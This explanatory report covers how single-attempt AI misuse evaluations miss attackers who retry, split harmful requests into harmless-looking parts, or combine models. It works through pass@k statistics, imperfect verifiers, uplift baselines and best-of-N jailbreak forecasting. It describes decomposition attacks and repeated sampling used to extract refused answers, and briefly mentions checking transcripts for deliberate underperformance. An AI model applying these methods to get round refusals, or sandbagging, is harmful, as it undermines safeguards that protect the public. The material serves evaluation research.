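# Retries, task splitting and combined models: what one-attempt AI misuse scores leave out

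## What a one-attempt score measures and what a persistent attacker adds

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do work that would help someone cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or planning an attack with a biological weapon. AI companies run these tests on their own models, and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also run them. The results inform decisions about whether to release a model and with which restrictions. Most of the models tested are large language models, which answer questions in text, write programs and, given the right software, operate a computer.

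The headline result is usually one percentage. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI point out in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) that many evaluations allow the model only a modest amount of work on each task and one chance to submit an answer. A person or group trying to use AI models to cause harm (an attacker) doesn't face these limits. An attacker can try again, break one question into several, take some of them to a different model and spend weeks fitting the answers together. Whether the percentage is a serious underestimate depends first on what it measures.

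### How an automated test works

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) defines an automated evaluation as one in which no human judges the individual answers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, wrote the guidance for outside testers.

The evaluator gives the model a set of tasks and scores what it submits. One AISI set, whose results McFadyen and colleagues reuse, consists of 71 "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to find a piece of text, the flag, hidden in a practice computer system. A program compares the model's submission with the true flag. For programming tasks, the scorer runs the model's code against prepared tests. For written answers, a second language model often grades the submission using a checklist written by experts.

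An evaluation gives the model a budget, which limits the tokens, attempts, money or time it can use. Tokens are the units of text a model reads and writes, each about three quarters of an English word. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions from many fields, McFadyen and colleagues take 64,000 tokens (roughly 48,000 words) as the typical budget in published tests, and they allowed 5 million. On the capture-the-flag tasks, the cap was 50 million. When a model fails under a small budget, evaluators can't tell from the score alone whether it lacked the ability or ran out of tokens. McFadyen and colleagues therefore want evaluators to publish a capability curve, which plots success against budget, instead of a single figure.

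Evaluators most often publish pass@1, the chance that a single attempt at a task succeeds, averaged over tasks. Suppose a test has ten tasks and the evaluator runs each of them five times. The model solves two tasks every time, five tasks once in five runs, and the other three never. The success rates are 100% for two tasks, 20% for five and zero for three, so pass@1 is 30%. The evaluator could instead report pass@k, with k equal to five, which counts the tasks solved at least once. The model solved seven of the ten, so the same fifty runs give a score of 70%. Averaging the runs only makes the estimate of a single attempt more precise, and doesn't show how often the model succeeds when given five chances. Under the guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, evaluators should document how they combine repeated runs, because the choice changes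 what the test measures.

One "attempt" can also include many submissions. In the main experiment of McFadyen and colleagues, the model could submit up to 999 answers in a run, and in one version of the experiment it was told after each submission whether the answer was correct. A 30% score under those rules is quite different from a 30% score when each run allows only one answer.

Pass@1 is still a useful measure. It takes few resources to run, lets evaluators compare models, and describes typical performance. The Network's guidance recommends an average for typical performance, but suggests worst-case statistics for risk assessment. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes automated tests as a common tool for organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but acknowledges that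 they cannot meet every objective.

### What persistence looks like: designing a home robot

A harmless project shows what an attacker could do that the score leaves out. Someone with no engineering training wants a small robot that can carry a laundry basket between rooms for two hours on one charge. Suppose a one-attempt test gives a model the whole request once, checks the resulting design, perhaps in a simulator, and finds that it doesn't work.

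The obvious next step is to retry. A model's answers vary from run to run, so the fifth design may work even if the first did not. But to know which design works, the builder needs a verifier, which is any means of telling whether an attempt succeeded. Here that could be a simulator or a bench with real parts. In an evaluation, the scoring program is the verifier.

The builder can also split the task and ask about batteries, motors and sensors in separate conversations. Researchers call this a decomposition attack when someone with a harmful goal splits the task into questions that look harmless alone, then combines the answers. The builder of a laundry robot has no reason to hide the goal, so splitting can help only if small questions are easier to answer well than one large one. Splitting also requires some knowledge, because a person who has never heard of a motor controller will not ask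 which one to buy.

Models have different strengths, so the builder may use one for the motor calculations and another for the control software. An attacker has a further reason to combine models, because the more capable one may refuse harmful work while a weaker one complies. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) takes this as its starting point.

The next step is integration, which means turning the partial answers into one usable result. Suppose the answer about motors specifies a pair that draws 40 watts, and the answer about sensors adds 10 watts for the cameras and onboard computer. Running for two hours at 50 watts takes 100 watt-hours. But the battery recommendation was only 60 watt-hours, because it was based on a lighter robot drawing 30 watts. Each answer was correct for the question as the builder put it, yet the robot stops after 72 minutes. A larger battery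 weighs more, the extra weight calls for stronger motors, and stronger motors draw more power, so somebody has to notice the mismatch and rework the design. The builder could paste all the answers into one conversation and ask the model to reconcile them. An attacker who does the same with a harmful project reassembles the original request, which the model may then refuse.

### Refusal and inability

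A query to a model can fail because the model refuses to answer or because it answers incorrectly. A guarded model is one that its developer has trained or filtered to refuse harmful requests. Developers often also keep a helpful-only model, a version without the refusal training, to test what the system can do when it does not refuse.

Suppose a shop that sells finished robots uses a model as its sales assistant and has instructed it to decline requests for complete designs. The builder's first query then fails, however much the model knows about robots. The model still answers questions about batteries, so splitting the task lets the builder use ability the model already had. If the model is poor at mechanical design, evading the shop's instruction gains the builder nothing.

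A score alone can hide whether a model refused or failed. In one part of *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues ran four models ten times each on a long virology exercise and scored every refusal as zero, the same as a worthless answer. That rule is reasonable for measuring what an ordinary user would obtain, but it gives only a lower bound on what the models know.

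System cards, the safety reports that companies publish with their models, sometimes give both readings. In 2026, Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run a harmful influence campaign. The finished model refused, and the helpful-only version was well below the capability needed for an autonomous operation, so removing refusals would not have been enough. The card for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 reports that, without safeguards, the model was somewhat more capable than its predecessor on most of Anthropic's cyber tests. With safeguards, the two were about equal, so those results alone would not have shown the improvement.

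It can be hard to tell whether a model refused or failed. A model may answer vaguely or leave out the part that matters without announcing a refusal, and the Network's guidance is to read transcripts of failed runs partly for this reason. Anthropic describes such a check on Claude Opus 4.6 in a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026). It randomly sampled 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests, some from a helpful-only snapshot, and had another Claude model grade them for signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or low helpfulness. The term "helpful-only" describes how a developer prepared a model, so evaluators still have to check whether the model did its best.

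How much a decomposition attack can add to a published score depends partly on whether the tested model could still refuse. In an invented example, a guarded model completes 5% of a set of harmful tasks in one attempt, its helpful-only version completes 40%, and an attacker who splits the tasks gets the guarded model up to 30%. That is six times the guarded score but still ten points below the helpful-only score, so an evaluator who reported the 40% has not underestimated what this attack can achieve. A test on a helpful-only model has already removed the refusals, so splitting can raise its result only by making the tasks easier to do. Splitting may just as well lower the result, since the answers to the parts then have to fit together. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) found such a loss where the model was willing to answer directly.

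Adding an allowance for evaded refusals to a helpful-only score would therefore count their effect twice. But if the model had only one attempt and a small token limit, the score still leaves out what retries and a larger token budget could add.

### Uplift, and compared with what

A high score does not show that the model makes an attacker more dangerous, because the attacker might have succeeded without it. Uplift is the gain in an attacker's success from using a model, compared with a stated alternative. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) calculate it by dividing the performance of people with the model by that of people who have only search engines and other ordinary tools. A ratio of 1 means no gain.

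Uplift is the success rate with a new model divided by the success rate with a baseline, so it depends heavily on which baseline is used. Suppose 45 of 100 novices design a working robot with the newest model, compared with 10 using the internet alone, 30 using a weaker open model (one that anybody can download and run) and 40 using last year's version of the newest model. The uplift is 4.5 against the internet, 1.5 against the open model and about 1.1 against last year's version. The comparison with the internet shows the total change due to AI. The comparison with the open model is more useful to a company deciding whether to release the new one, because people already have the open model and nobody can take it back. The comparison with the previous version is the least demanding and, used alone, the most misleading over time. Four successive releases that each raise the success rate by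 a factor of 1.2 roughly double it in total, even though none of them looks alarming individually.

Anthropic's virology trial for Claude Mythos Preview seems to show the same effect. According to jc-aiwiki's *claude mythos preview*, an unofficial summary, participants using the model made 4.3 critical failures on average, against 6.5 with the earlier Opus 4.6 and 11.6 with the internet only. If those figures are right, participants with Mythos Preview made 34% fewer critical failures than those with Opus 4.6 and 63% fewer than those with the internet only.

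The baseline also depends on what materials participants have. Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate overall as novices with only the internet. That figure is a ratio of odds; accuracy itself was about 5% without models and just over 17% with them, or roughly three and a half times as high. But on the long virology exercise, where every participant received the key scientific paper at the start, the two groups scored about the same. The researchers suspect that the paper had already given participants much of the help a model would have provided. An attacker who starts with good documents may likewise gain less from a model than one who starts with nothing.

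Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) build this distinction into *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, their study for Amazon of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) misuse. They measure separately how much a model helps people plan from scratch and how much it helps people improve an existing plan. Some model-assisted plans received ratings equivalent to expert instruction, but the study confirmed material uplift over public tools only in the radiological domain, so a high rating evidently does not establish uplift by itself.

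Organisations use the word "uplift" differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that RAND, a US research organisation, counts any increase in human performance from access to AI, that the UK institute confines the term to harmful tasks, and that OpenAI has used it for changes between versions of a model, without human participants. When uplift is expressed as a ratio, it is infinite if nobody in the comparison group succeeds. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that as a warning that the model has made something newly possible, but in a small trial the lack of successes may be luck. If 10% of people could do the task unaided, a group of ten would still contain no successes about one time in three.

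Zhang and colleagues warn that single-attempt testing may overestimate as well as underestimate what people can do with a model. In their own trial, the models working alone often outscored the novices who were using them. With the robot, the model could recommend the right battery and the builder could still buy a cheaper one, or the builder might never ask about batteries. Automated tests may also favour tasks that a program can score easily, such as drawing a wiring diagram rather than doing the wiring, a bias the Network acknowledges in its guidance.

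For this reason, Vaccaro and colleagues want every uplift study to test the model alone as well as people with and without it. They add a synergy ratio, which divides the performance of people with the model by that of the people alone or the model alone, whichever is better. If the newest model produced a sound robot design 60% of the time by itself, the novices who reached 45% with its help would show an uplift of 4.5 over the internet and a synergy of 0.75. The model would have helped them a great deal, but they would still have done worse than the model alone.

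## The mathematics of retrying, checking and chaining steps

Of the ways in which an attacker can go beyond a one-attempt test, retrying is the easiest to put into numbers. Suppose a model solves a task with probability p each time it starts afresh. It then fails with probability 1 − p, and it fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k, provided the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the next. The chance of at least one success is what remains:

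pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, twenty independent attempts have a 64% chance of producing at least one success. Each attempt adds less to that chance than the one before. The first adds five percentage points and the twentieth adds less than two, because the twentieth matters only if the previous nineteen have failed.

Evaluators do not know p. They run the task n times, count c successes and estimate pass@k from those two numbers. The obvious method is to put c/n in place of p, but on average this gives too low a figure, as *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) pointed out in presenting the estimator that evaluators now commonly use:

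estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, and the fraction is the share of those choices that contain no success. If the model solved a task once in 12 runs, 462 of the 924 ways to choose six runs leave out the successful one, so the estimate of pass@6 is 50%. Putting 1/12 into the first formula would give 41%.

The estimator is unbiased, so its errors average out over many repetitions, but a single estimate can be far off. After one success in 12 runs, a 95% confidence interval for p is 0.2% to 38%, which corresponds to a pass@6 of 1% to 95%. The estimator also needs at least k runs, as *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) emphasises, so it cannot directly estimate pass@100 from 12 runs.

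### Uneven tasks

The first formula holds for a single task, but it can give a badly wrong result when applied to the average of a whole test. Suppose two tests of 100 tasks both have a pass@1 of 5%. In the first, the model has a 5% chance on every task, and with twenty attempts at each it solves about 64 of them. In the second, it has a 50% chance on ten tasks and no chance on the other ninety. Twenty attempts at each are almost certain to solve the ten and never solve the rest, so pass@20 is 10%. If an evaluator publishes only the 5%, readers can't tell these two cases apart.

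Any unevenness in task difficulty lowers pass@k compared with a test that has the same pass@1 but equally hard tasks, because pass@k counts a task once, however often the model solves it. If a model solves an easy task fifteen times in twenty, fourteen of those successes add nothing to the score, though they would have counted on harder tasks. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves in general that applying the formula to the average success rate gives an upper bound on pass@k.

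The effect is large in real data. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports how Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, did on 128 competition mathematics problems. On average, the model solved a problem in 27% of attempts. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten attempts at each would have solved 96% of them. The success rates measured for each problem imply only 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128. A model may still solve such problems with enough attempts. In Bay and Yearick's analysis of the same model on the same kind of problem, the model solved 98% of the problems at least once when given 10,000 attempts at each.

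This long, slow climb is typical. On any one task, each new attempt shrinks the chance that every attempt has failed by the same factor, so that chance falls exponentially. The average failure rate across a test often falls more slowly, as a power of the number of attempts. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, trace the difference to a small number of very hard tasks, which remain after the model has solved the others. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, for example, the share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts is 1/(k + 1). Nine attempts leave 10% unsolved and 99 attempts leave 1%, so cutting the failures tenfold takes about ten times as many attempts. On a single task with a 50% success rate, cutting the chance of failure tenfold takes only three or four more attempts.

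### Thirty failures in a row

The hardest tasks in a dangerous-capability test often matter most, and they are also the ones on which evaluators see no successes. The estimator then gives zero for every k up to the number of runs. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic allowed up to 30 attempts in its published cyber tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, more than any other evaluation in the paper's comparison. Thirty attempts are still too few to rule out rare successes. If the success rate p were 10%, all 30 runs would fail about 4% of the time, so by the usual 95% standard, 30 failures only show that p is below roughly 9.5%.

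A model that solves a task 2% of the time will fail every run in more than half of thirty-run tests, yet an attacker who makes a hundred attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. Schaeffer and colleagues describe this as a limit of resolution, because an evaluator with n runs cannot measure success rates between zero and 1/n.

Testing more tasks lowers the upper limit on a model's average success rate but barely changes the limit on any single task. If a model fails all thirty runs on each of 20 tasks, the 600 failures put its average success rate below about 0.5%. But an average of 0.5% could come entirely from one task with a success rate near 10%, which matters to an evaluator concerned that the model might complete any one of the tasks.

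### Telling good answers from bad ones

Pass@k counts a success even if the person using the model could not have recognised it. If the model gives the builder of the laundry robot 20 designs, each with a 5% chance of working, there is a 64% chance that at least one works. But if the builder can't tell which designs will work and has parts for only one robot, the chance of success is 5%, the same as with a single design. With parts for three robots, it rises to 14%. The builder would have to build all 20 to reach 64%. Designs are easy to produce here, so the number the builder can test determines the chance of success.

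*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) defines the loss as pass@k minus the success rate after selection, which is 59 percentage points for the builder with one set of parts. People without a reliable verifier can try simpler substitutes, such as taking the answer the model gives most often. Bay and Yearick examined 256 attempts by a very small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, at each of 500 mathematics problems. A correct answer appeared at least once for 88% of the problems, but the most common answer was correct for only 45%, and that second figure barely changed after about 64 attempts. When the answer a model is most likely to give is wrong, more attempts make the vote more likely to select it. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) had already found many problems for which correct answers appeared only rarely. Voting also requires separate attempts to produce identical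 answers, which can happen with numbers but almost never does with robot designs.

Another substitute is to ask other models to judge the answers, but these judges tend to make the same mistakes. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems were accepted as correct by at least six of eight judge models. Bay and Yearick cite a panel of nine judges whose errors overlapped so much that it was worth only about two independent votes.

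Many real verifiers lie somewhere between a vote and a perfect test. Suppose the builder has a simulator that passes every working design but also passes 5% of the faulty ones. For somebody who picks at random among the designs that passed, Iyengar gives the chance of success with N designs as

success = (a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

where s is the chance that a design passes and a the chance that it both passes and works. In this case a is 5%, and s is 9.75%, made up of the 5% that work and one in twenty of the 95% that don't. The first factor, a/s, is the share of passing designs that really work, about 51%. The second is the chance that at least one design passes. Twenty designs give a 45% chance of success, and no number of designs can take it above 51%. If the simulator passed 20% of faulty designs, the ceiling would be 21%.

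This ceiling applies to a person who acts on a single answer. If the builder instead generates designs until three have passed the simulator, which takes about 31 designs on average, and then builds all three, the chance that at least one works is 88%, compared with 14% for three unchecked designs. A fairly crude check therefore helps a lot when someone can also run a few real trials, and an evaluator who asks only whether an attacker has a perfect verifier will miss this.

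False positives, meaning wrong answers that pass the check, make up a larger share of passing answers on harder tasks. If a verifier passes only 1% of wrong answers, 96% of the answers that pass are right on a task the model solves 20% of the time, but only 9% are right on a task it solves once in a thousand attempts. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports the same tendency in mathematical answers. The more attempts a task had needed before an answer passed, the more likely that answer was to be a false positive.

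In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models write short programs, accepted those that passed a basic set of tests, and ran the accepted programs through a much more thorough set. Weaker models produced a larger share of programs that passed the first set and failed the second. As a result, some weak models could not match one attempt by a much stronger model, even with unlimited retries. When they assigned a penalty to each wrong program that passed the basic tests, the best number of attempts was often below ten. It could be zero if the penalty exceeded the value of a correct program. Iyengar measured a different quantity, the chance that a wrong program passes the tests. On three sets of programming tasks, this chance rose with the strength of the model, although stronger models wrote fewer wrong programs. For verifiers that give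 a score instead of a yes or no, Iyengar attributes the rise to the choice of passing mark.

How much this limits an attacker depends on the field. Wei and colleagues argue that cyber tasks tend to have strong verifiers, since an intruder usually knows at once whether a login or decryption has worked. The only comparable test of a written plan may be to carry it out.

### Chains of steps

Serious projects have many steps, so even a small failure rate at each step can make the whole project likely to fail. Suppose building the robot takes ten steps, each of which goes right 80% of the time. The chance that all ten go right is 0.8^10, or 11%. If the builder notices failures only when the finished robot won't move, they have to start again from the beginning, and three attempts at the whole project give a 29% chance of at least one success.

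If the builder checks each step on the bench before going on, with up to three tries at each, a step fails only when all three tries fail, which happens 0.8% of the time. The whole chain then succeeds 92% of the time (0.992^10). This also takes less work than three complete attempts, which use 30 steps. The checked version needs about 12 tries on average, because most steps go right the first time.

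| Method | Chance that the ten-step project succeeds |
|---|---|
| One attempt, no checks along the way | 11% |
| Up to three attempts at the whole chain | 29% |
| Up to three checked tries at every step | 92% |

These figures assume that every step can be checked. If nine steps can be checked and the tenth can't, success falls from 92% to 74%, and if only five can be checked, it falls to 31%. A check on the final product does not necessarily help with the individual steps. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) states formally that a verifier for completed outputs need not give any information about which intermediate candidate to keep. If the robot drives across the room, the builder knows that all ten steps went right, but if it stands still, the builder learns little about which step went wrong.

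One difficult step can also largely determine whether the whole chain succeeds. If nine steps each succeed 80% of the time and the tenth only 5%, three checked tries at each step give the project a 13% chance of success. Allowing twenty tries at the difficult step, and still three at each of the others, raises that to 60%. An average success rate over the ten steps doesn't show which step most needs extra tries, and an evaluator who tests steps separately needs to know how the attacker would divide attempts among them.

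A passing check also doesn't guarantee that the parts will work together. The robot's undersized battery, for example, would have passed a bench test. Integration is a separate step with its own failure rate, and it often has the fewest checks before the end.

### What the formulas assume

The calculations rest on three assumptions: attempts are independent, the person can recognise a failure, and starting again costs nothing but another attempt.

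Attempts are nearly independent when the same model starts the same task afresh each time. Bay and Yearick compared five separate sessions of 256 attempts per problem and found that a problem's success rate varied between sessions hardly more than chance would produce. Their measure of dependence, on which 0 means none and 1 means that the attempts in a session all succeed or fail together, was about 0.0007. Differences between problems made results on the whole test so uneven.

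Attempts are not independent when they build on one another. Kazdan and colleagues exclude methods in which the model revises its work based on earlier results, but a person who keeps at a project for weeks will usually revise in this way. If the chance of success starts at 5% and rises by one percentage point with each attempt, there is a 63% chance that at least one of ten attempts will succeed, compared with 40% if every attempt has a 5% chance. Dependence can also reduce the benefit of continuing. Wei and colleagues observed that a model acting as an agent, issuing one command after another, sometimes gets stuck and repeats itself, and giving it more turns in the same run then does little.

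Attempts by a second model are not necessarily independent of the first model's either. Iyengar found that the success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and another small model, Gemma-7B, had a correlation of 0.80 across problems, so the two mostly failed on the same ones. For a given number of attempts, adding a second model helps only if it does better than the first on the tasks the first has not yet solved, and its average score is a poor guide to whether it will.

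Unlimited restarts are realistic only for some tasks. A person analysing a program on their own computer can start over as often as they like, but a login page may lock the account after several wrong passwords. Wei and colleagues call a setting like the login page a stateful environment, meaning that the effects of past actions persist, so an attacker cannot undo a failed attempt and start over. In their model, an attacker in such an environment gets one attempt (k = 1) and has to improve beforehand on other data.

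Many cases will fall between one attempt and unlimited attempts. Suppose each try at the robot has a 5% chance of working, and each failure has a 20% chance of wrecking the only set of parts. The chance of eventual success is then 5 / (5 + 0.2 × 95), or 21%, no matter how many tries the builder is willing to make. This is the same figure as for the simulator that passed 20% of faulty designs, because in both cases each wrong attempt has a one-in-five chance of ending the search.

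### Forecasting many attempts from few

Estimating pass@1000 directly for 150 tasks would take at least 150,000 runs. An evaluator can instead measure how unevenly difficulty is spread across the tasks and calculate pass@1000 from that. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) did this with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Two numbers, α and β, set its shape. When α is small, many tasks have success rates close to zero.

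*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turns the idea into a forecasting method called SABER. The paper covers models with safeguards, so a "success" in its data is an answer to a harmful request that the model should have refused, but the statistics are the same as for any other task.

The method has three stages. The evaluator first makes a small number of attempts, n, at each task and counts the successes. A standard fitting procedure then finds the α and β that make those counts most likely, allowing for the luck involved in so few attempts. The final stage relies on a scaling law, a formula for how success changes with the number of attempts. For a large number of attempts N, the share of tasks still unsolved is approximately a constant times N^(−α). Because the same constant applies at n and at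 N, the evaluator can cancel it out and start from the measured result:

forecast pass@N = 1 − (1 − pass@n) × (n / N)^α

Suppose a model has solved 70% of tasks within 100 attempts, and the fitted α is 0.4. Increasing the attempts to 1,000 multiplies the unsolved 30% by 0.1^0.4, or about 0.40, which leaves 12% unsolved and gives a forecast of 88% solved. With an α of 0.2, the forecast would be 81%.

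Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 harmful requests in 12 set-ups, which combined three ways of making the requests, two models and two automated judges. They made 10,000 attempts at each request to establish the true figures, then used SABER to forecast the result at 1,000 attempts from only 100 of them. The forecasts were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. A simpler method, putting each request's observed success rate straight into the formula for pass@k, was off by 12.04 points because it treats a request with no success in 100 attempts as one that can never succeed.

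SABER's largest error was a forecast of 82.5% when the true figure was 88.6%. Nine of the 12 forecasts were too low and two were too high. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that SABER tends to underestimate and have not yet explained why. The Beta distribution passed their statistical test of fit in nine of the 12 set-ups. They attribute the three failures to an excess of requests with success rates close to 0 or 100%, which the fitted curve could not reproduce.

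SABER's basic forecast also makes no allowance for tasks that are truly impossible for a model, because a Beta distribution gives every task some chance of success. The forecast therefore approaches 100% as N grows. Feng and colleagues describe an extension that treats a fraction of tasks as unsolvable, which puts a ceiling on the forecast. But a task that fails a hundred times could have a true success rate of zero or of one in ten thousand, so that fraction is hard to estimate from the data SABER is meant to work with.

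Errors by the automated judges also affect the results, since a single false positive in 1,000 attempts counts as a success. A judge that mistook one refusal in a thousand for an answer would report that the model had answered 63% of the requests after 1,000 attempts, even if it had refused every time. For one combination of model and method, the measured figure was 97.6% with one judge and 88.0% with the other. SABER forecasts what a given judge will report, including that judge's mistakes. The test also covered only one set of requests and two fairly small models, and a forecast for one set of tasks, one model and one method may not hold for another.

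Other work gives mixed support for this kind of forecast. Kazdan and colleagues fitted a Beta distribution to mathematics, programming and harmful-request data. Their forecasts were more accurate than those from the older method of fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the early results, which sometimes predicted success rates above 100%. Iyengar, whose method also starts from a spread of difficulty, found no advantage over curve fitting when forecasting pass@k alone, but did find one when an imperfect verifier capped success. Kazdan and colleagues suggest that curve fitting may become more viable for companies that can run far more attempts. With their data, they could not resolve success rates below one in 10,000.

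The best way to divide runs among tasks also depends on what the test is meant to estimate. For pass@1, repeated runs on the same task soon add little. Bay and Yearick calculate that, for estimating the average over a whole test, 10,000 attempts at one mathematics problem are only about as informative as two independent attempts, and they advise using the remaining runs on more problems. Forecasts of pass@k depend on the hardest tasks, so Kazdan and colleagues direct extra runs to whichever tasks have the fewest successes so far. Feng and colleagues found in simulations that, with 10,000 runs in total, about ten runs at each of 1,000 tasks gave the most precise estimate of α. Few dangerous-capability tests contain close to 1,000 tasks, and when the set of tasks is fixed, evaluators can only add more runs per task.

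All of these forecasts concern fresh attempts. A capability curve plotted against tokens also includes longer work within one attempt, so it may have a different shape. Evaluators should at least check whether the curve is still rising when the budget runs out.

### Uplift as a gap between two curves

Persistence also helps people without a model, so measuring uplift means comparing two success rates that both rise over time. The size of the gap depends on when they are compared.

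Suppose a hobbyist has a 5% chance of getting the laundry robot to work in any given week, or 10% with help from a model. The same formula applies, with weeks in place of attempts.

| Weeks | Without the model | With the model | Gap (percentage points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 5 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 34% | 57% | 23 | 1.7 |
| 13 | 49% | 75% | 26 | 1.5 |
| 52 | 93% | 99.6% | 6.5 | 1.1 |

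The gap grows for about three months and then closes, because nearly everybody eventually succeeds. The ratio, which is how Vaccaro and colleagues express uplift, falls from the start. A one-week trial would show a gap of five points, which would be hard to distinguish from noise unless the trial was large. A year-long trial would show a gap of 6.5 points, which might suggest that the model hardly mattered. Yet the expected time to a working robot is 1/p, so the model cuts it from 20 weeks to 10 however long the trial lasts. The relevant figure depends on how long the person can keep going. If their money runs out after two months, the 23-point gap matters most, but if they have no deadline, the model mainly saves them time.

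The gap closes over time if everybody within each group has the same weekly chance of success, but short trials cannot test that assumption. Suppose half of the unaided hobbyists have a 10% chance each week and the other half would never succeed, while everybody with the model has a 10% chance. The first-week success rates are still 5% and 10%. After a year, half of the unaided group and almost all of the aided group have succeeded, leaving a gap of about 50 points that will not close. A one-week trial is therefore a poor guide to a year for the same reason that pass@1 is a poor guide to pass@k, which is that chances of success are uneven, though here the unevenness leads to an underestimate of what the model adds.

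## Experiments that give models more attempts and larger budgets

How much a real model gains from more attempts and larger budgets depends on how its chances of success vary from task to task, and on whether it keeps making progress as a run gets longer. Nobody can calculate either in advance, so researchers have raised the usual limits and measured the effect. McFadyen and colleagues published one such experiment in June 2026, using seven tests in software, mathematics, medicine, general expert knowledge and cybersecurity.

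### Seven tests with higher limits

The main part of the study covers six models: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 from Anthropic, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4 from OpenAI. The companies released them between May 2025 and March 2026, and both have released stronger models since. Each model took five tests. TerminalBench contains practical command-line jobs, SWE-Bench Pro contains repairs to real software, and FrontierMath contains very hard mathematics problems. On HealthBench, the model replies to people in medical conversations, and a second model grades the replies against criteria that physicians wrote. The fifth test was Humanity's Last Exam.

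McFadyen and colleagues also included AISI's existing results from its 71 capture-the-flag exercises and from The Last Ones, a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. Ten models had attempted the exercises, and five had attempted the network. Some of these models were also in the main group, so the study covers 12 models altogether.

On the five main tests, each model attempted every task ten times, five times under each of two sets of rules, and started fresh each time. The token limits ranged from 5 million to 30 million per run and covered both what the model read and what it wrote. A model that uses software tools re-reads the conversation before each step, so a hundred steps with a 100,000-token conversation use 10 million tokens even if the model writes very little.

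Models can hold only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation passed 130,000 tokens, the software replaced the older parts with a summary the model had written. Without these summaries, many long runs would have ended early regardless of budget.

Within a run, the model could submit an answer, then improve it or try something different and submit again. Under one set of rules, the software confirmed only that it had saved the answer. Under the other, it reported whether the answer was correct, and the run ended at the first correct one. Runs also ended when the model ran out of tokens, or when another model judged that the last three or more submissions were all the same.

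The table compares the limits in published tests with those in the experiment. The gains are averages over the six models and both sets of rules.

| Test | Tasks | Usual limit (tokens) | Limit in the experiment | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | 86 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
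| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains are quite uncertain. On FrontierMath, the 11.7-point gain is about one and a half problems out of 12, and the newer models may have seen some of these public problems in training. On both tests, the reported spread around the average gain was almost as large as the gain.

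The two smallest gains, on SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, have different explanations. Published tests on SWE-Bench Pro already allow up to 16 million tokens, so the experiment less than doubled the limit. Some testers allow only about half a million tokens and would miss much more of what the models can do. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this study and related work, reports a gain of about 25% on the two software tests when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, the experiment allowed more than 600 times the usual limit, but all six models had stopped improving by 16,000 tokens. A shortage of tokens evidently didn't hold them back, though McFadyen and colleagues leave open whether different software around the model or a different way of grading would have shown a larger gain.

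The gain on TerminalBench was small, but all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens, so the experiment didn't reach their limit.

### Trying again, with and without being told the result

McFadyen and colleagues also compared each run's first submission with everything the model submitted later in the same run. Resubmission raised scores on all five tests, from 6 points on FrontierMath to 17 points on Humanity's Last Exam.

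On Humanity's Last Exam, much of that gain came from feedback. Resubmission added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when it wasn't. The researchers had removed multiple-choice questions, so the models couldn't work through the options. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. On the other three tests, feedback made no statistically significant difference to whether the model eventually succeeded. On TerminalBench and FrontierMath, the models could run programs, so they could probably find many of their own mistakes before submitting.

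The 25-point gain applies to someone who has a verifier. For an exam question, the verifier is the answer key, and someone who has the key doesn't need the model. For software, it may be a test that comes with the job. McFadyen and colleagues therefore consider such feedback most realistic for tasks such as programming and formal proof, and less realistic for open-ended expert questions.

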